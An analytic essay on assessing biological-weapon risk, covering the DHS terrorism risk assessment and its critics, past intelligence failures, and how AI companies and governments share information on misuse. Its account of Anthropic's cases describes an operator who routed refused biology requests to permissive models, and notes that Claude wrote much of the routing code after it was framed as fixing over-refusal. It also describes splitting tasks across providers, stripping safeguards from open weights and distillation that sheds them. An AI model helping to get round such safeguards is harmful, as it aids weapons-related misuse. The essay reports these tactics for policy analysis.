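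It is not entirely clear who the experts were. The committee reported that most came from Battelle, but DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the review, said that intelligence analysts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. Both accounts could be true if Battelle's staff estimated the technical steps. It matters who estimated the terrorists' choices, because an engineer at Battelle can judge how hard it is to dry a bacterium but has no special knowledge of what a terrorist group wants.

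For the last term, DHS estimated how much of an agent attackers could make, how well they could spread it and how much treatment would reduce deaths. Only six of the 28 agents were contagious, so most of the ranking concerned local attacks and had little bearing on pandemics. For those six, DHS used a standard epidemic model, which tracks people as they move from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered.

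The committee thought the epidemic modelling was far too detailed for the available data. DHS objected that the committee had looked at a model proposed for the 2008 assessment instead of the one used in 2006, and that DHS's own figures drew on more than 2,800 scientific articles. Even with good data, however, modellers may disagree. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist whose comments DHS quoted, recalled that leading modellers disagreed about smallpox after September 2001 despite having excellent records of past epidemics. They took several years to trace the disagreement to their assumptions about when patients become infectious and how fast health services would respond.

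The assessment's main product was a ranking of the agents. DHS divided every result by the total risk, so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to 1, and did not publish the total. The committee gave the example that if the country installed cheap detectors everywhere and cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the numbers in the ranking would stay the same. They would also stay the same if AI doubled the risk from every agent. Such a ranking therefore cannot provide the baseline risk that anyone assessing the effect of AI needs.

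DHS answered that its customers wanted relative risk. An official from the White House Homeland Security Council had told the committee he was satisfied with the product, and DHS said it could remove the normalisation with "a push of a button". This is a fair reply if the purpose is to decide which vaccine to buy first, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an attack is likely at all.

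### An attacker who adapts

The committee's most important objection was that DHS's event tree gave each of the terrorists' options a fixed probability, as if their choices were like a pump failure in a reactor. If the government bought a large stock of anthrax vaccine, the estimated deaths from an anthrax attack would fall, but the estimated probability that terrorists choose anthrax would not change. A real group that heard about the vaccine might well switch to something else. The committee therefore argued that DHS should have calculated the probability of each choice as part of the analysis instead of using it as an input.

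A second chapter, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three alternatives. One is a decision tree, in which the analyst works out at each choice which option would do the most damage and assumes that the terrorist takes it. Another is based on game theory. The third treats the problem as three moves. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is to hand. If d is the defence, a the attack and m the response, the defender looks for the d that gives

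minimum over d of { maximum over a of [ damage(d, a) − greatest mitigation(d, a, m) ] }

The committee also recommended "red teaming", in which people act as the terrorists, as an inexpensive way to find what the defenders have overlooked.

Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given al-Qaeda a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability of choosing aircraft, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is not quite convincing, because multiplying small probabilities is correct if each is right given the ones before it, and many small risks can add up to a large one. A stronger argument is that al-Qaeda chose the target and the weapon for the damage they would do together. An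 expert who estimates each choice without considering that damage is likely to underestimate the probability of the most harmful combinations.

The arithmetic was also disputed. One stage of the assessment estimated how many times a group could attack before someone stopped it. If the group has a 90 per cent chance of evading capture each time, the correct average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 attacks. The original formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's proposed replacement gave 91. DHS conceded one mistake in the whole assessment and said it had not affected the results. The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies. This was much harsher than the committee's interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". DHS complained that two leading committee members had received the full assessment at least three months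 before the interim report was published, though it accepted that the report might already have been in preproduction.

DHS replied that its analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had said in a meeting that this was possible. DHS also argued that the alternatives assume terrorists know far too much. Biological attacks involve many steps with unintuitive effects, and even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the result. A realistic model would need good data on what damage the terrorists *believe* each option would do, and nobody has such data.

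Ezell and colleagues developed this defence in their 2010 article, arguing that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from an earthquake in this respect. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Steven Bennett, the article's second author, had managed the assessment at DHS, and Gerald Brown, who replied the following year, had sat on the committee.

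*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) begins with cases in which the attacker learns the defender's estimates. Unlike earthquakes, attackers can respond to forecasts. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who expects strong defences against the top two and little success with the bottom two will choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker, who has no idea what will work, will choose whatever the experts ranked first, so even a random ranking would prove correct.

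Secrecy would solve this problem but not the next one. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the standard analysis recommends defending against B alone.

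Now suppose the attacker can do some research and find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns it would, and attacks with B. Otherwise he falls back on A, which still has a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is:

- Defending against B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Defending lightly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

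The light defence is now the better one, although the defender's knowledge has not changed. The choice depends on what the attacker can find out. If he can investigate both plans thoroughly, the chance that he attacks at all falls to 72 per cent, because he sometimes learns that neither would work. The example is about terrorists in general, but it applies fairly well to AI. A model that helps someone check a plan may make success more likely, but it may also change which attack he chooses or lead him to give up. Tests of uplift on a fixed task miss these last two effects.

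*Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) offers a later compromise. Its method assumes that defenders act rationally, but it keeps a probability distribution over attackers' decisions to represent the defender's uncertainty, rather than assuming that attackers do the most damaging thing they can.

The critics seem right that fixed probabilities are a poor guide to choosing defences, and DHS seems right that real terrorists are not perfect planners. But the committee's alternatives do not give the probability of an attack either. The committee advised DHS to drop the first stage of the tree, how often groups begin attacks, as "a distracting embellishment", and to evaluate hypothetical attacks instead. This is reasonable for a government dividing up a defence budget. But we need that frequency to judge how far AI raises the risk of a pandemic, because AI could well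 change it by tempting people who would never otherwise have tried.

### What governments knew in four cases

Secret intelligence went badly wrong or came late in each of the four cases that have most shaped thinking about biological weapons. This is evidence against the claim that governments understand the threat better than anyone else.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and persuaded some Western scientists. Western governments suspected that a wider programme existed but badly underestimated its scale until Vladimir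 Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

Intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme and later overestimated it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded them into weapons. It admitted the full extent of this only in 1995, after years of UN inspections and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. By 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that the programme was active and mostly larger than before 1991. Much of the case for mobile production plants came from a story invented by a single Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence handled and American analysts could not question. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile and no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. A presidential commission concluded in 2005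 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can attempt biological attacks without the authorities noticing. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and from 1990 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, partly because the anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. In June 1994 the cult killed people with sarin in Matsumoto, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. A US Senate inquiry found that American agencies had taken almost no notice of the cult before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The authorities learned of the biological attempts mainly from the investigations that followed.

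The cult's failures also bear on the dispute about adaptive attackers. Aum looked for whatever would work and turned to chemicals when its biological weapons failed, much as the committee would have expected. But it also sprayed a vaccine strain over a city, so it clearly did not know which choice would do the most damage. DHS had argued that attackers lack this knowledge.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. For years the FBI concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former government scientist who was innocent. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory who had helped it examine the evidence. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Research Council review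 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a security clearance, legitimate access to anthrax and decades of experience, so intelligence about foreign terrorists would not have revealed him. He also seems not to have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters advised the recipients to take penicillin.

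These four cases are famous largely because they went wrong, so they probably make governments look worse than they are. A plot that the police stop early may stay secret for years. The cases still suggest that governments have an advantage in finding out what a known suspect or country has done. Defectors, inspectors and detectives established most of what is now known about them, and no company or university could have done their work. Governments were much worse at noticing unknown suspects, judging the size of a hidden programme and recognising that a programme had ended.

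### Secret knowledge and forecasts of rare events

People with access to secret evidence do not necessarily forecast well. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security and received 85 replies. Serving administration officials did not take part, but many respondents had spent their careers with access to secrets. They included the former CIA director James Woolsey and David Kay, who had led the search for weapons in Iraq.

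In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), each expert separately estimated the chances of a nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical attack. Lugar inferred from their answers that the combined risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and 70 per cent over ten, but he gave no calculation. The five-year figure is the survey's best-known result, although the experts did not estimate it themselves. Lugar acknowledged that the four answers could not simply be compounded, because the risks were not independent. If they had been, the ten-year averages would have combined to about 80 per cent.

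*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) shows how quickly other writers dropped the qualifications when they described Lugar's survey. One article described the estimates as the risk of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere in the world. A blog post misreported the percentages, which were estimates of likelihood, as a 30 to 40 per cent increase in likelihood.

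The average estimate of the chance of a biological attack alone within ten years was 32.6 per cent, while the median was only about 20 per cent, so a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. Carl Bialik of The Wall Street Journal suggested at the time that weapons experts are naturally biased towards overstating the risk, since greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Intelligence agencies have a similar incentive, because they expect far more blame for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes.

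No major biological attack followed in those ten years, although a few people posted letters containing the toxin ricin. A decade without a major attack is roughly what the experts' estimates implied, because an event with a probability of 20 or 30 per cent usually does not happen. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore too quick to remark, at the end of 2009, that 2010 would have to be a dreadful year for the five-year estimates to prove valid. Lugar's combined forecast came true in a sense when sarin killed hundreds of people in the Syrian suburb of Ghouta in 2013, though most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian army rather than the terrorists Lugar had worried about.

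It is hard to tell a good forecaster of major biological attacks from a bad one. Suppose one expert gives such an attack a 32.6 per cent chance in a decade and another gives it 1 per cent. If the decade passes without an attack, the evidence favours the second expert by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1, because the first had put the chance of that outcome at 67.4 per cent and the second at 99 per cent. It would take roughly eight consecutive decades without an attack for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. Weather forecasters become accurate because they learn every day whether they were right. Nobody gets such regular feedback on forecasts of biological attacks, even with a security clearance.

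Secret evidence can greatly improve a forecast about a particular group. An analyst who knows that a cult has bought a fermenter and recruited a virologist has good reason to raise the estimated likelihood of an attack. But secret files contain very little evidence about how many unknown people might try once AI makes the work easier, since those people have not yet done anything.

### States and their perceptions of each other

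The DHS assessment was about terrorists, but states have more money, better laboratories and, if Andy Weber is right about Russia, China and North Korea, existing weapons programmes. In its public arms control reports in recent years, the US State Department has also judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and raised concerns about China and Iran, though it has revealed little of the evidence. State programmes can also cause harm by accident, as in the leak at Sverdlovsk.

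Satellites and intercepted purchase orders can help establish what a state is able to do. Its intentions are much harder to judge, partly because vaccine research and weapons research use many of the same tools. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy there, argues that perceptions may drive the risk from states more than capability does. He points out that it is not obvious why a state would want biological weapons. They are cheap and could be devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable compared with other arms. A government that pursues them usually does so for a larger purpose, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime, and its interest can change with that purpose.

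Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their interpretation of ambiguous signals more than on facts, and that they generally assume the worst of a rival. American politicians and AI executives have called for the United States to keep its lead in AI and to shut China out, while prominent people say that the same technology might end humanity. Chinese leaders could interpret this as a threat, despite American reassurances. If they came to suspect that the United States also wanted biological weapons, they might start or expand their own work as a precaution, and American leaders would see that work as confirmation of their fears. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

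Paxton offers this as a possibility and cites no evidence that anyone in Beijing has reasoned this way. The Soviet case makes it more plausible. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been convinced that the Americans were secretly continuing it. This false belief helped sustain the largest biological weapons programme in history. The mechanism resembles the one Brown and Cox describe, because in both cases the threat depends partly on what the defender does and says. Testing an AI model, however thoroughly, cannot measure this kind of risk. Diplomats and intelligence analysts who study the other side's leaders are more likely to detect it, although the record on Iraq suggests that they can be confidently wrong.

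Congress has considered asking for a broader assessment. The Congressional Research Service cites a Senate bill, S. 4363, as an example of how lawmakers could direct the next biodefence threat assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology, which means applying engineering methods to reprogram cells. The assessment would also consider how to modernise the government's biosecurity powers and programmes. The 2006 assessment included only one engineered agent among its 28. Attackers have never used most of the agents that engineering might produce, so analysts would have even less history to work from and depend even more on expert judgement. The National Research Council's committee foresaw part of this problem and proposed a quick screening method for new or engineered agents, to help analysts decide which ones deserved a full study. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session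 ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

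## How information passes between companies and governments

Analysts assessing engineered pathogens have no past attacks to learn from, so knowing what current technology can do matters even more. AI companies have much of that knowledge, but they have to decide which requests to block and which users to ban, usually without knowing which groups are looking for a weapon. Hersman and Nelson describe a "dangerous silence" between the two sides in a February 2026 Time commentary that RAND republished.

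Their basic point, that companies lack classified intelligence and governments lack technical knowledge and data on suspicious users, is hard to dispute. They also suggest, without giving evidence, that AI companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because the companies lack the classified data to fulfil them. Commercial competition seems a simpler explanation.

Hersman and Nelson's argument about the focus on pandemics is stronger. A company that doesn't know what real groups are attempting will probably test for the worst disaster it can imagine. It may then overlook help with evading export controls, or chemical weapons and improvised explosives, which they consider more probable. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports their point that a smaller attack can be a warning of a larger one. None of the agents it used before the Tokyo subway attack spreads from person to person, so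 a company watching only for pandemic viruses would have had no reason to notice the cult.

Companies have filled part of this gap. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical as well as biological weapons, and in September 2026 the company reported adding classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. But the thresholds concern catastrophic damage, so they would not cover an attack like the Rajneeshees'.

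### Testing before release

CAISI and UK AISI test some models before public release. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and both companies also work with UK AISI. The developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The institute tells the developer what it found and may publish a summary.

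Companies and governments share information most easily when it concerns safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI examine its protections against biological misuse in unusual depth, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Such findings are easy to share because they are specific and rarely classified, and engineers can usually address them. Information about threats passes much less easily, so although the institute learns what the model can do, the developer does not learn whether anyone is trying to misuse it in those ways.

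Access also depends on politics. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review for up to 30 days before release. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the government had not yet set up the process and that companies were unsure which agency was in charge. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, while the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), officials were mainly worried about hacking. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety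 measures and lawmakers were calling its strategy "ad-hoc". A review designed around cyberattacks could still give government biologists an early look at a model, but only if they are included.

The testing institutes also need funding. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opposes the Trump administration's proposed budget cuts for CAISI and NIST. It also recommends that CAISI test advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. The 2024 agreements covered only two makers of general-purpose models.

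### Classified tests and cleared staff

Agencies other than CAISI hold most of the government's secrets about weapons. To involve them, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. CAISI contributes access to models and experience of testing them, and the other agencies contribute specialists who know what a weapons programme requires. They are supposed to produce joint tests and assessments, but little about the taskforce's biological work is public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has produced them.

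Secret knowledge is hard to use in testing an AI model. Suppose a defence laboratory knows from classified work that most people who try to make a certain weapon fail at one particular step. Asking the model about that step on the developer's servers would reveal both the step and its importance. The laboratory could run the model on a classified network instead, but the developer would then have to trust the government with the weights, its most valuable trade secret. The laboratory could also ask about a similar, harmless problem, but then nobody could be sure that the result applied to the real one.

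Secrecy also makes the result difficult to report. If the model answers correctly, the developer's engineers need to know what to block, and they may not have clearance to hear it. Agencies can write a less secret version, known as a tear line, but an engineer who learns only that a model is worryingly good at "one production step" can't do much about it.

Hersman and Nelson want partnerships staffed by "cross-cleared personnel", who could see both government intelligence and company data. Clearances would help, but an American company generally needs a government sponsor to obtain them, and foreign citizens, who include many AI researchers, rarely qualify. A cleared employee who learns something alarming also cannot tell uncleared colleagues why a release should be delayed.

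Classified testing of AI models began with nuclear weapons risks. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Energy Department to develop the ability to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, including in classified settings. He asked agencies only for a roadmap toward classified tests in chemistry and biology.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, had started testing Claude in April 2024. It then worked with Anthropic on a classifier to detect conversations about building a nuclear weapon, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations. They solved the problem in four steps:

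1. NNSA specialists wrote a list of signs that distinguish work on a nuclear weapon from harmless talk about reactors, medicine or policy. They kept it at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
2. Anthropic built a classifier based on the list.
3. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations, so that no real user's messages had to leave the company.
4. After adjusting it, Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real traffic.

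In the artificial test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gave its overall accuracy as 96 per cent. The classifier raised false alarms on real traffic, particularly when events in the Middle East prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic dealt with these by having a model review groups of flagged conversations together. Outsiders cannot judge how good the list is because they cannot see it, but the method let each side use the other's knowledge without giving up what it most wanted to protect.

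The method requires someone who can write the list, and American law makes this much easier for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their explosive material is "restricted data", or what lawyers call "born secret", from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case some months later, after others had published similar material. The law cannot prevent every disclosure, but it has given the Energy Department decades of practice in deciding which information is restricted.

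Biology has no equivalent category. The government can classify work that it does or pays for, but generally not what a university or company discovers independently. Much of what a malicious person would want to know is already in scientific journals. Far more people also have legitimate reasons to ask about biology. Hardly any civilians need to know how to build a bomb, but vaccine developers have to understand how viruses infect people and evade immunity. A list of suspicious topics in biology would therefore cover a good deal of ordinary medicine. No single agency has the NNSA's authority over the subject. Several departments share it, and they have different secrets and different ideas about what is dangerous.

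### Briefings and access for agencies

A company can also brief officials directly. In May 2026 OpenAI said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its plans for GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life sciences model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had recently met several times with the White House and about six agencies to discuss biological dangers. It is unclear whether these were the same briefings.

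Briefings are quick and don't require a contract or a classified network, but the company chooses what to present. Officials can ask questions, but they can do little to check the answers without access to the model or the underlying results. OpenAI is also a government supplier, which gives it reasons to describe its models as both powerful and well controlled. Buntz lists a $200 million Defense Department pilot and deployments at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

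Government agencies may learn more about AI models by using them. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced expanded access to GPT-Rosalind for selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore is using it to help design and evaluate medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it in protein engineering, including work to characterise biological threats. Scientists who use a model every day will discover strengths and weaknesses that a briefing would miss. However, their experience will come from defensive work, and someone still has to pass their findings to the people who assess threats.

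### Exchange among developers

When one company bans a user, the user can open an account with another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, a member might describe a new way to get around its filters so the others can check whether it works on theirs.

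The Forum does not publish what its members exchange, so it is hard to judge how well the exchange works. Its members are competitors, and a company that reports a weakness reveals it to its rivals. The exchange also leaves out most makers of biological AI tools. In its July 2026 brief on agents and tools, the Forum warned that combining the two may create capabilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate either one alone. A university and a frontier developer could each test their own system, find nothing alarming and have no regular way to compare results.

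Users can divide their work in the same way. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran a network of fake dating profiles, using Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models for smaller jobs. No single exchange with Claude revealed the deception. Someone who split a biological project between providers would be at least as hard to notice, because each part might look like normal research.

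### Reports of suspicious users

Companies can report users to the police or intelligence agencies and share their messages, payment details and internet addresses. They have to decide how much evidence justifies a report. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided against it because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent attack. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

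Reporting everyone who looks suspicious would not work. Suppose that people have a million conversations about biology with a model in one month, and ten of them are with someone planning an attack. A classifier that correctly flags 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about ten dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged conversation in a thousand would be dangerous. American banks and other financial firms face a similar problem. They file millions of suspicious activity reports a year and seldom learn what happened to them, so they get little help in telling useful reports from useless ones.

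An agency with a list of known suspects could find the ten plotters much faster if they were on the list. But the agency could not easily give the list to an AI company without revealing whom it was watching.

### Anthropic's five cases

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how much a company can learn from its users' messages and where it needs help. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and warned that identifying them could put them in danger.

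| Subject | What Anthropic could see | What a government would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | A grant application for work on how the virus spreads and evades immunity; the authors seemed to be civilians, but a military institute was to do the work | Why a military institute was involved, and who would use the results |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks; file labels suggesting that the group had real virus samples | Who funded and supervised the group, and how safely it worked |
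| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A full grant application, drafted with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour, for work on weakening a virus | Which of a reseller's customers wrote it, and what else the laboratory does |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, in a state-supported search for medicines such as painkillers | Whether anyone was using the same software to design harmful molecules |
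| Toxins | Work for a national research programme, with instructions to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports | From whom the researcher was hiding it, and why |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the application. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States and used a service with "zero data retention", meaning that nobody stores the messages. Its developers also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also shared its findings with the authorities and the other AI companies affected.

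Anthropic then watched the operator improve the system. One test failed if any forbidden biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of this code because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals. The research continued, and new documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. This might have been an attempt to get past the filters or an accurate description of different experiments. Someone with access to the laboratory's records could find out which, but a company reading edited drafts probably cannot.

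Anthropic was more confident about the purpose of some conventional weapons work. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, test-fired one and returned within hours to ask why it had failed. The purpose of biological research is rarely so obvious. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the situation was "incredibly nuanced". News coverage lost some of this nuance. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* described the work as possible biological weapons development.

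Legality under international law also depends on purpose, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans holding biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Messages to a chatbot may reveal the type of agent but rarely the quantity. A government would need to look for evidence such as large purchases of production equipment, work on delivery systems or a secret military budget. Even an honest answer from a scientist might not reveal the work's purpose, since, as Anthropic points out, most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat did not know the true purpose of theirs.

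It is hard to tell how common such work is, because Anthropic chose these cases as examples and cannot read messages that are not stored. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The five cases also suggest how governments could adapt the nuclear method to biology. In the venom and toxin cases, Claude's biological classifier allowed most of the work, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that companies also need information about users' accounts and institutions. Governments could provide some of that information. A list of front companies or of laboratories that work for a weapons programme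 would be more useful than a list of forbidden topics, and would block fewer innocent scientists. Sharing the list might reveal intelligence sources, so officials would probably share only part of it. The list would also have to be accurate, since a mistake could cut a legitimate laboratory off from the best models.

### Information hazards, privacy and trade secrets

Biologists debated information hazards long before chatbots existed. By 2011, two research teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that journals omit important details from the teams' papers, but reversed its position after the papers were revised, and both appeared in full in 2012. The board had struggled to find a way to share the details with people who needed them for public health while withholding them from everyone else.

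AI companies and governments both struggle to share their findings without helping attackers. An attacker can learn from a detailed test result which model to use and for which task. A list of the requests that a filter blocks shows which ideas experts find most worrying, and publishing a way around the safeguards helps others copy it. Developers can reduce some of this risk by giving the full results to a testing institute and a summary to the public, but then fewer people can find mistakes. Anthropic withheld most details of its five cases, which makes it hard for independent scientists to judge whether the work was as worrying as the company thought.

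Privacy can conflict with sharing information. Businesses use zero data retention to stop AI companies from keeping their confidential documents, but it also hid the virologists' requests. Anthropic now argues that some data retention is necessary for safe access to its models in biology. Retention would help investigators, but it would also create a store of sensitive research that hackers could steal or governments could demand. In the United States, a company that searches messages on the government's instructions may count as the government's agent, in which case constitutional limits on searches would apply. Agencies therefore have legal as well as political reasons to let companies decide what to look for.

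Companies also worry about trade secrets. A thorough tester would want to see a model's weights, its training data and the design of its filters, all of which would interest a rival. This information could reach rivals because government staff sometimes leave to join AI companies, and agencies buy from several competing developers. The nuclear classifier avoided most of these problems because Anthropic built and ran it on its own systems, but a government that wants to check a developer's claims about capability usually needs more access than that arrangement requires.

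### Developers outside the channels

All these channels depend on companies choosing to cooperate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Once the weights are public, users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

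Governments and companies can test a published model without asking its developer. Anthropic did this with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download by February 2025. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that month that R1 had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing dangerous biological information.

Some foreign models also get part of their ability from American ones. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and it did not acquire the original's safeguards. Anthropic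 has a commercial interest in this argument, but if the argument is right, an American test of Claude also provides evidence about what foreign models with weaker safeguards may soon be able to do.

Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that stronger safeguards on frontier models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because specialised tools do the most important design work. He writes that in 2022 perhaps one in a thousand designed proteins worked in the laboratory, too few for a small team to make much progress, but by 2025 about half did. A chatbot company's user reports and briefings would not reveal who was using these specialised tools.

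Tests of the leading closed models can still give governments some warning. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may well have changed since then. If it is still several months, a testing institute that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has roughly that long to tell the agencies that track weapons programmes, stock vaccines and regulate DNA suppliers, before people can get the same ability from an open model and use it without a company monitoring them.

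## Who is given the task of assessment, and who checks the developers

A warning from a testing institute helps only if somebody has to act on it. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, the company that built a model decides whether to release it. The three jurisdictions differ in how much officials can learn before release and what they can do if the findings concern them.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
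|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers; government testers if the developer agrees | Developers; UK AISI if the developer agrees | Developers, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can also test |
| Who judges the biological threat | Intelligence agencies, FBI and DHS | Intelligence services, police and defence scientists | Mainly national governments |
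| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What happens if they disagree | Officials can persuade, or use laws written for other purposes, such as export controls | UK AISI can advise the developer and ministers | The European Commission can fine the developer or have the model restricted or withdrawn |

### American orders and accords since 2023

President Biden came closest to making assessment compulsory. His October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, to make companies that trained very large models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations during training for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts the genome model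 Evo 2 at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the biological threshold but far below the general one. Biden also told DHS to assess how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but he gave no agency the power to stop a model's release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 appeared.

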